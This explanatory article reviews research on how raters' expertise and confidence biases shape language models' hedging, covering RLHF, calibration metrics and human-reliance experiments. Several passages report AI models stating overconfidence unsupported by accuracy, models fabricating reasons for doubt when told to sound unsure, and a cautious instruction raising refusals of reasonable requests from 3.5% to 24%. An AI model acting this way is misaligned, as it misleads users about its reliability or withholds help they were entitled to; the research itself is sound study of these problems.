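# How evaluator expertise shapes a language model's expressed uncertainty and hedging

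## What does it mean for a model to hedge, and who rates its answers?

A large language model learns to predict which words come next by training on a large amount of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions in a way people find useful. In much of this further training, people read answers and mark the better ones, and the model learns to produce answers like those. Raters react to the manner of an answer as well as its content, so their tastes can affect how sure a model sounds. Raters who know the subject may reward different things from those who don't.

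*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares three answers to the question of what the capital of Mauritania is. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a strengthener, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a weakener, or hedge. All three give the same correct answer, but they differ in how much they encourage the reader to rely on it. The strengthener suggests that checking would be a waste of time, while the weakener suggests looking it up. The plain statement doesn't explicitly express certainty or doubt, though listeners usually take a flat assertion to mean that the speaker knows.

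Plain statements matter because models produce so many of them. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without asking how certain they were, only 5% of the answers indicated any level of certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

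Linguists use the term "epistemic markers" for words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as *undoubtedly* and *I think*. Some markers don't clearly signal certainty or doubt. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes markers that point to a source, which strengthen a claim if the source is a scientific journal and weaken it if the source is hearsay. Assertiveness is the broader quality of sounding sure, which an answer can have through its detail and tone even without a marker.

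Counting hedges is a rough way to measure doubt, because people also hedge out of politeness, and more often towards a boss or a teacher, as Ulmer and colleagues note. Someone who says "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that you did. The words are also vague. In the studies Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Researchers who need numbers use such averages. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, uses a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to match hedges to probabilities.

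### Calibration

A hedge helps the reader only if it appears on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model expresses 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 97 were correct, it would be underconfident by 7 points.

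Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this sum to answers given with different levels of confidence. The researcher sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

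If the model gives 300 more answers, all as "60% sure", and 180 are right, this second bin has no gap. The ECE for these and the 100 answers above is then 100/400 × 20 + 300/400 × 0, or 5 points. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

A model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches "70% sure" to every answer has no calibration error, but its reader cannot tell which answers to check. Calibrated hedging therefore requires more than a correct average. The model must also hedge more when its answer is more likely to be wrong, and not otherwise.

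Words give no percentage to put into a bin, so Ulmer and colleagues use a statistic called Yule's Y. It compares the cases where marker and outcome match (a strengthener on a right answer, a weakener on a wrong one) with the cases where they don't. Suppose a model strengthens 50 answers, 40 of them right, and hedges another 50, 40 of them wrong. The square root of the product of the two matching counts is 40, and that of the two mismatched counts is 10. Y is the difference between these roots divided by their sum, which is 30/50, or 0.6. The score ranges from −1, when every marker is placed backwards, to 1, when every marker is placed correctly. The commercial models they tested covered the whole range, depending on the subject and the social setting the prompt described.

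### Internal probability, stated percentage and wording

"Confidence" can refer to three things in a language model. The first is the internal probability that the model computes for each possible next word. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher with access to the model can read off the probability it gave to option B. The second is the percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The third is the wording of the answer itself, including any markers of certainty or doubt. A single model might give option B a probability of 0.55, report "90%" when asked, and otherwise just write "The answer is B".

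Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* for using hedging words as the signal of a model's uncertainty, because developers often hide the model's internal probabilities and few people talk in scores out of 100. But a percentage or a "probably" is generated like any other text, and need not match the model's internal probability.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability the model had given to the option it chose. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the internal probability as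 the truth, since it can also be badly calibrated. The stated ratings also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

A rater who compares two answers sees the wording and perhaps a percentage, but not the model's internal probability. The rater can therefore reward a well-placed hedge only if they have another way to tell that the answer is doubtful.

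### How ratings reach the model

The standard method for turning ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. People rank or compare different answers to the same prompt.
2. Where several people have judged the same answers, the developers combine their judgements, for example by majority vote.
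3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives any new answer a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The reward model usually works on differences between scores. In the textbook account by Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

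$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where r is the score. Scores of 3.0 and 1.2 give a predicted preference of about 86% for A. Training shifts the scores until the predictions fit what the raters chose. If raters pick the confident version of an answer over a hedged version more than half the time, everything else being equal, the confident version ends up with the higher score, and the last step of RLHF pushes the language model towards it. A penalty for straying too far from the original model limits the push. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, so they depend on the same raters.

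Bista lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in such data, and suggests fact-checking, expert labels and grounding in retrieved documents as remedies. This advice comes from a textbook and isn't backed by an experiment showing that expert labels solve the problem.

InstructGPT, the best-known early use of the method, still hedged after training with human raters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI built this forerunner of ChatGPT with the help of 40 contractors. They list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among its remaining faults. They also say that the model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. According to Coyne, OpenAI chose contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers, with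 75% as a soft cut-off. This screening selects people who judge as the designers would, but it doesn't test whether they know medicine or law.

### What makes a rater an expert

People use "expert" to describe raters with any of at least three advantages. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as a cardiologist's knowledge of heart drugs. The second is training in the rating task, which can include worked examples, agreed categories of error, and practice with the scale. The third is a reference answer known to be correct, which lets even a rater who doesn't know the subject mark a wrong answer as wrong.

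These advantages affect the rating of hedges in different ways. A rater with subject knowledge may know that the evidence on a drug is unsettled and that "may help" is the right way to put it. Task training can teach raters to reward such phrases or to mark them down, depending on who wrote the instructions. A reference answer shows whether the model was right, but it helps little in judging whether doubt was reasonable.

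*Counting on Consensus* (2026) treats subject knowledge and task training as separate influences. In its account, specialists apply difficult concepts more consistently, while novices vary more until feedback and examples narrow the spread. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of translation ratings, nearly separates the two influences. It gave 35 professional translators and 82 non-expert assessors the same training materials for the rating scheme, though only the translators also had to pass a test in correcting translations. The shared training makes subject knowledge a more likely explanation for any difference between the groups, but time spent could also explain it, since the translators took a median of 14 minutes over each segment and the assessors 5.

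Reference answers can also be used to screen raters before the main evaluation begins. For a Russian-language benchmark, *Eye of Judgement* (2025) trained raters and then compared their scores on trial tasks with reference answers, requiring a match of 0.7. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists each made 1,050 ratings, using the same questions and scales as crowdworkers. The specialists mostly agreed, but they differed often enough that the paper warns against treating even expert ratings as ground truth.

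Readers of published studies often can't tell these advantages apart. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no figures for agreement between raters in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

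Subject knowledge is the kind of rater expertise that matters for hedging. An expert rater has training in the subject of the answer they are judging, and a lay rater does not. The label depends on both the person and the question, so a lawyer who rates an answer about antibiotics is a lay rater.

### Who the raters are today

Crowdworkers supplied much of the early preference data, and their choices are still used. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on two public collections. One, from Anthropic, contains annotators' choices between chatbot replies. The other draws on Reddit users' votes in forums such as AskScience and LegalAdvice, where people, not models, write the answers and nobody checks what voters know.

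Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to improve AI models, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reports that in September 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, cut about 500 jobs, mostly generalist "AI tutors", and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. These figures show where companies were spending money, but they don't give any model's rater mix (the shares of its training judgements made by lay and expert raters), because such contractors also do work other than comparing answers.

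Some raters are AI judges, language models that grade or compare answers in a person's place. Coyne describes training on their judgements as a major trend, since these cost far less than human ones. Developers may give the judges written principles to apply. AI judges have their own biases, as Bista warns, and these may include a bias towards confident prose.

### Three claims about expertise and hedging

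The idea that raters' expertise shapes a model's hedging combines three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

1. **Lay raters reward confidence.** Between two answers with the same content, people without training in the subject tend to prefer the one that sounds surer.
2. **Expert raters reward calibrated hedging.** People with that training prefer a hedge where the answer is likely to be wrong, and do not prefer it where the answer is solid.
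3. **The rater mix sets the model's wording.** If a larger share of the training judgements comes from experts, the model's verbal confidence moves towards what experts reward.

The most direct starting point for the claim about lay raters is a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in human preference datasets used for training. However, the study looked at annotators in general and had no group of experts for comparison.

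The claim is that experts reward calibrated hedging, not just hedging in general. A doctor who likes caution in every answer rewards hedging regardless of how likely the answer is to be right, and a specialist who is sure of the answer may find any hedge irritating. To distinguish these cases, a study needs ratings of both hedged and unhedged answers, with right and wrong answers of each kind.

The claim about the rater mix is causal, and it also depends on other choices developers make, such as how they pool conflicting ratings and whether they use proper scoring rules to score the model's stated confidence against the right answer. Researchers could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model, one on lay ratings and one on expert ratings of the same answers, and comparing how they hedge. No such experiment is known, so the claim has to be inferred from studies of raters, reward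 models and training.

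## How do readers take confident and hedged wording when they cannot check the answer?

Long before chatbots, psychologists ran experiments on how people respond to confident and hesitant advice, mostly with students judging fictional advisors or witnesses. A rater who doesn't know the subject of an answer is in much the same position as those students. Neither can judge the content, so they have to rely on other signs, including how sure the speaker sounds.

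Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave college students two fictional financial advisors' forecasts of how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. The advisors' confidence also affected how much the students thought each advisor knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought each had made. Price and Stone called the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is more often right the confidence heuristic.

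Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is often sensible. In much of the earlier research that Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) review in *Cheap talk and credibility*, more confident speakers were also more accurate. The heuristic fails when speakers can sound sure without effort or penalty, and a language model can write "certainly" as easily as "possibly".

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

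Confidence can make a speaker less credible once listeners learn of a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett (2007) summarises in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a court transcript, in which the key witness was either sure or unsure and either did or didn't make a mistake about when a campus thief left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the sure one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure one more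 credible, although the mistakes had nothing to do with the accident.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed in 2008 that people assume a speaker's confidence is justified until they get evidence about it, and then judge the speaker by how well confidence and accuracy match.

Sah and colleagues tested how much depends on getting that evidence. Their participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win lottery tickets for accuracy. For each photograph, an advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture gave a ten-pound range and a percentage confidence. The researchers made the advisor either sure (95% on average) or unsure (30%), and either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. In the first study, all 184 participants learned the true weight after each one. The second study had 377 participants in three groups. One got free feedback on the advisor's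 accuracy, one got none, and one could buy it for a lottery ticket per photograph.

The participants who got free feedback gave these average credibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Advisor | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Sure and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Being right mattered most. Unsure advisors did clearly better than sure ones when both were wrong and slightly worse when both were right, though in the second study the gap between the right advisors was small enough to be due to chance.

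Without feedback, participants rated the confident advisor higher than the unsure one (3.54 against 3.20), and the advisor's accuracy did not affect the ratings. They also moved their estimates 93% of the way towards the confident advisor's figure, but only 60% towards the unsure advisor's.

The group that could buy feedback resembles raters who could look an answer up but would lose time doing so. Confidence made people less likely to check. Of the participants with a sure advisor, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure advisor. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a sure advisor and 42% towards an unsure one, while confidence made no difference among the buyers. However, participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

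### Which kinds of uncertainty put people off

These findings may reflect a dislike of advisors who seem unsure of themselves rather than of uncertainty itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separates the two possibilities in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They judged confident advisors more favourably than advisors who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisors lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. When they chose between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

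The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people didn't like it when a confident-seeming advisor added "probably". In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to numerical advice. In all but one of the studies they compared, people tended to follow the advice more when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

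These results suggest that whether lay raters punish a hedge depends on its wording. "There's a 70% chance of rain" and "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" can express the same doubt, but only the second is likely to make raters think less of the speaker. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. If that finding holds, ratings could discourage the hedges that do the most to make people check.

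Gaertig and Simmons also asked about events that nobody could be sure of in advance. Many questions put to a chatbot have a settled answer, so a hedge suggests that the speaker doesn't know it. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* by Palmeira and Heath (2025) gives some support to this distinction. They measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisors more expert, except where the context suggested the matter was fairly certain. The experiments covered financial advice, product performance and sport. Lay raters may therefore disagree about a hedge, and a developer who recruits reflective people could get different ratings without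 hiring any specialists.

### Confidence in answers from language models

The most detailed evidence about readers of model answers comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects up to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal probabilities varied widely, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

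Most participants knew too little to judge the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answers after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the participants told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The participants scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't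 convey.

In the second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations in nine styles. The researchers had told the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to do so in a long explanation, a short one, or a bare sentence with no reasons. They spread the styles evenly across the questions, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. Readers' confidence still rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", whichever model had written the answer. The longer versions also differed partly in content, because a model told to sound unsure often made up reasons for doubt. The bare sentences differed only in the stated confidence.

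Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answers, so length alone can sway a rater. The long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare sentences had about 9. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high-probability ones. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers without subject knowledge can therefore use calibrated hedging well, but they can't tell it from hedging placed at random. The participants estimated whether an answer was correct but weren't asked which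 answer they preferred, and a person might trust a hedged answer less while approving of its honesty.

How much uncertainty information readers see, and where they see it, also affects how they respond to an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, and others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for single words. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. People may have assumed from the uncertainty information that someone had already checked the answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

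### The same hedge in another language

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences between participants can't explain a difference between the two.

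Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues add that people rely on plain statements even more than on strengtheners. This fits earlier reliance experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

In a separate test, the researchers asked models to answer MMLU questions with a marker in each answer. GPT-4o used weakeners in 59% of its Japanese answers, while its English and French answers mostly had moderate or strong markers. The extra hedging didn't protect Japanese readers, because the bilingual participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers probably take each hedge as a weaker sign of doubt.

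Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying the rate at which people relied on strengtheners by the share of answers with strengtheners that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and about 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). For Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, the Japanese figure is 55%. The calculation assumes that people would rely on strengtheners as much for exam questions as they did for geography trivia. This matters for training because a rater's language affects how they take a hedge, independently of what they know.

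### Lay readers of medical answers

People often cite *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that confident AI answers fool the public. GPT-3 answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and four physicians rated 56% of its answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' own. The difference between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers was not statistically significant, and trust ratings followed the same pattern.

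Lay readers clearly had trouble spotting poor medical answers, but the experiment didn't vary confidence, and some of the paper's examples suggest that confident wording wasn't the reason. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's reply began with a flat "No", while GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". Other AI answers began by saying there was no definitive answer or test. The doctors' replies were often terse and full of typos, and participants found them harder to understand. Clearer writing may have persuaded readers whether or not the answers sounded confident.

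The contrast with experts is also weaker than it looks. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three physicians who did know the source rated the AI answers lower on all three measures. Expert ratings can therefore reflect raters' opinions of AI as well as their medical knowledge.

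### What "rare" and "likely" mean to doctors and patients

Lay and expert raters may also disagree about a hedge because they take it to mean different probabilities. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes people as fairly consistent with themselves but not with one another. One person takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another takes it to mean at least 75%.

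Official scales don't agree on how to put a probability into words. A side effect that 20% of patients get is "very common" on the European Union's scale for medicine leaflets, while an outcome with a 20% chance is "unlikely" on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale. *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks* (Harris, Tran and colleagues, 2022) sets out both scales.

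Laypeople often interpret probability words very differently from their official definitions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of lay readers. On average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk, at least a hundred times the EU's definition of 0.01% to 0.1%. The average interpretation of "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across studies, while the official definition is 1% to 10%. In 10 of the 12 samples asked about format, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

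Harris and colleagues asked 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons in training which expressions they used for surgical risks. The surgeons listed 84, including 56 that were each given by only one surgeon. When the researchers asked surgeons and laypeople what the ten most frequent expressions meant, laypeople gave higher figures and disagreed more among themselves. A Sheffield study of 57 clinicians and 290 patients (sample sizes from Healthcare in Europe) found the same two differences. But the clinicians' expertise didn't make their readings precise, as the middle half of their figures for "high" risk ranged from 10% to 40%.

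In some studies that Harris and colleagues review, laypeople also placed words for frequent events lower on the scale than professionals did, so their readings were closer to the middle at both ends. If this carries over to answers in general, "very likely" sounds less sure to a lay rater than the specialist meant, and "very unlikely" leaves more room for doubt. However, these studies asked about the risk of an event, not about a speaker's confidence in an answer.

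### Predictions for lay and expert raters

Lay raters who can't check the answer are likely to prefer the more confident of two answers, and probably the longer one, whether or not it is right. This preference should be strongest when the alternative is "I'm not sure", and weaker or even reversed when the alternative is a stated probability or range. If raters are allowed to search for the answer, they should still miss confident errors more often than hesitant ones, because people check confident speakers less.

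For a rater who knows the answer, the ratings that Sah and colleagues collected allow a rough calculation. In their first study, sounding sure gained an advisor 0.33 points when right and cost 0.61 points when wrong. If p is the chance of being right, sounding sure pays on average when

$$0.33\,p > 0.61\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.65$$

For the free-feedback group in the second study, the threshold is about 0.81. Without feedback there is no threshold, because the sure advisor did better whether it was right or wrong. Informed raters would thus reward confidence on answers that are probably right and hedging on the rest, which is roughly what calibrated hedging requires. The exact thresholds mean little, because they come from ratings of advisors who were always right or always wrong. The informed participants were also mostly students who had learned the answer, like raters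 given a reference answer.

Even an informed rater's preference about hedging would often have no effect on training. In the table above, an unsure advisor who was right scored far higher than a confident one who was wrong. An expert comparing two such answers would presumably pick the right one however it was worded, so the choice would train the reward model more on accuracy than on hedging. The expert would choose based on wording mainly when both answers are right or both are wrong.

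The photograph task also can't show how people treat a hedge that correctly reflects unsettled evidence, because every weight had a true value. Some signs of good judgement appear only over many answers. Palmeira and Heath found that advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even if it was lower on average. Even an expert rater can't notice this variation from two answers to a single question.

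## Do lay raters reward confidence?

Experiments on credibility give only indirect evidence of what raters will reward, because RLHF depends on which answer people prefer. Two studies of language models, from 2023 and 2024, come closer to measuring that preference. Hedged or cautious answers did worse in both, but the results differ on whether confident wording helps.

### Relying on an answer or looking it up

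Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to test people's reliance on an AI agent named Marvin. Twenty-five people in the United States each saw 106 questions about capital cities, along with the first words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...". They could rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The researchers chose capitals that few quiz players know, so participants had little besides the wording on which to base their decision.

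Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 89% of the time, on plain statements 86% and on answers with weakeners about 10%. Leaving out a hedge therefore had almost the same effect as adding "I'm certain". Reliance rose with the confidence of the phrase, from 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 44% for "I think it's", 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's" and 100% for "I know it's".

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. They won a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. For the first group, Marvin's markers always matched the truth, and players made the right decision 97% of the time. For the second group, Marvin expressed confidence in five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% of the later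 ones, when the markers were reliable again. For the third group, Marvin hedged on five right answers instead. These players did worse at first (66%) but later recovered almost completely (98%). The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so typical users may do worse.

Overconfidence thus did more lasting harm than excessive hedging. People who rate answers for training usually don't get this feedback, so their situation is more like that of the first 25 players.

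### Hedges in preference data

To find out what raters prefer, Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets of paired texts, in which one text is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They counted how many chosen and how many rejected texts contained a strengthener or a weakener. The last column below is calculated from their figures and would be 50% if these markers made no difference.

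| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with the marker was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

Weakeners and strengtheners were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. Plain statements did best, and the trivia players treated these as confident answers.

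The bias against hedges is small, and some of it may not come from people. Zhou and colleagues describe all four of their datasets as human-annotated, but one is a synthetic set from a developer known as Dahoas. The others are OpenAI's datasets of answers to questions and of summaries, and Anthropic's collection of chatbot replies. OpenAssistant trained a public reward model, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), on all four. On held-out pairs, the model picked the preferred text 62% to 71% of the time for the three other datasets and 99.88% of the time for the synthetic one. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern in the synthetic pairs reveals which text is preferred. Zhou and colleagues give one combined result for the four datasets, so the synthetic pairs could have made the bias look larger or smaller than it is.

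Raters may also reject hedged texts because those texts are wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with weakeners. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap for newer models that nobody had asked to hedge, with error rates of 64.0% for hedged answers and 40.2% for unhedged ones.

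A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each pair contains one hedged and one unhedged answer with these error rates, and that whether one is right doesn't depend on the other. Then only the unhedged answer is right in 38% of pairs, and only the hedged answer is right in 14%. Consider a rater who has no opinion about hedges, picks the right answer in 69% of these pairs, and chooses at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. This rater chooses the hedged answer

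$$0.14 \times 0.69 + 0.38 \times 0.31 + 0.48 \times 0.5 \approx 0.45$$

or about 45% of the time. That leaves a gap of roughly nine percentage points in favour of the unhedged answer, which is about the size of the bias in the preference data if the 9% is also in percentage points. Summaries and casual chat don't always have a right answer, so the calculation doesn't show that correctness explains the bias. But Zhou and colleagues didn't check which texts were correct, so their data can't rule it out.

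### A much larger penalty in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant's reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. If the scores follow the usual formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and weakeners implies a predicted preference of 99.7% for the plain statement, much stronger than any preference in the human choices.

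However, the question in this test was always "What is the capital of X?", and Zhou and colleagues describe the response as a marker such as "I think it's", apparently with no capital after it. They ran 183 such pairs using 30 common phrases. The reward model had learned from complete texts, so its scores for fragments may be a poor guide to how it scores a full answer with a hedge in it. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" also looks more like a failure to answer than "It's" does. The test is some evidence that one early reward model strongly penalized hedging, but it is poor evidence of what human raters prefer.

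The same study compared models at different stages of training. When prompted to express certainty, the base GPT-3 model and the version trained on example answers both used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and final versions, though the study couldn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other training. This pattern is consistent with a bias against hedges in the ratings, but other things also changed between versions, so the shift may not be due to the raters.

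### Assertive answers and quality ratings

Preference datasets record which text raters preferred but not why. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge separate qualities of news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions.

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria the raters thought important. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt also lowered it, but by much less.

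In the second experiment, five models were given hidden instructions to write authoritatively and persuasively, or to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. Other versions used simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the quality, errors and style of 1,500 answers. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, so one could statistically account for about 46% of the variation in the other (0.68 squared). The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53.

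Raters scored assertive answers slightly higher in quality than ordinary ones, and cautious answers lowest. As in the preference data, caution lowered the ratings more than assertiveness raised them.

A correlation of 0.68 is large, but several things besides a preference for confidence could produce it. The crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a well-written, useful answer is likely to be persuasive whatever its tone. Hosking and colleagues say that good answers might seem more assertive.

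Caution also changed the content of the answers. One model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, it gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and a brief explanation of how to make ordinary gin. A user who wanted the recipe had good reason to rate this answer lower, even if they didn't mind hedging. Across the models, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their error comparison, but they don't specify whether the correlation includes them. If it does, the low ratings for refusals may explain part of the correlation.

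The cautious instruction was to express doubt on every topic, however well the model could answer, so it didn't produce calibrated hedging. The experiment therefore can't show what crowdworkers think of an answer that hedges only on the doubtful parts.

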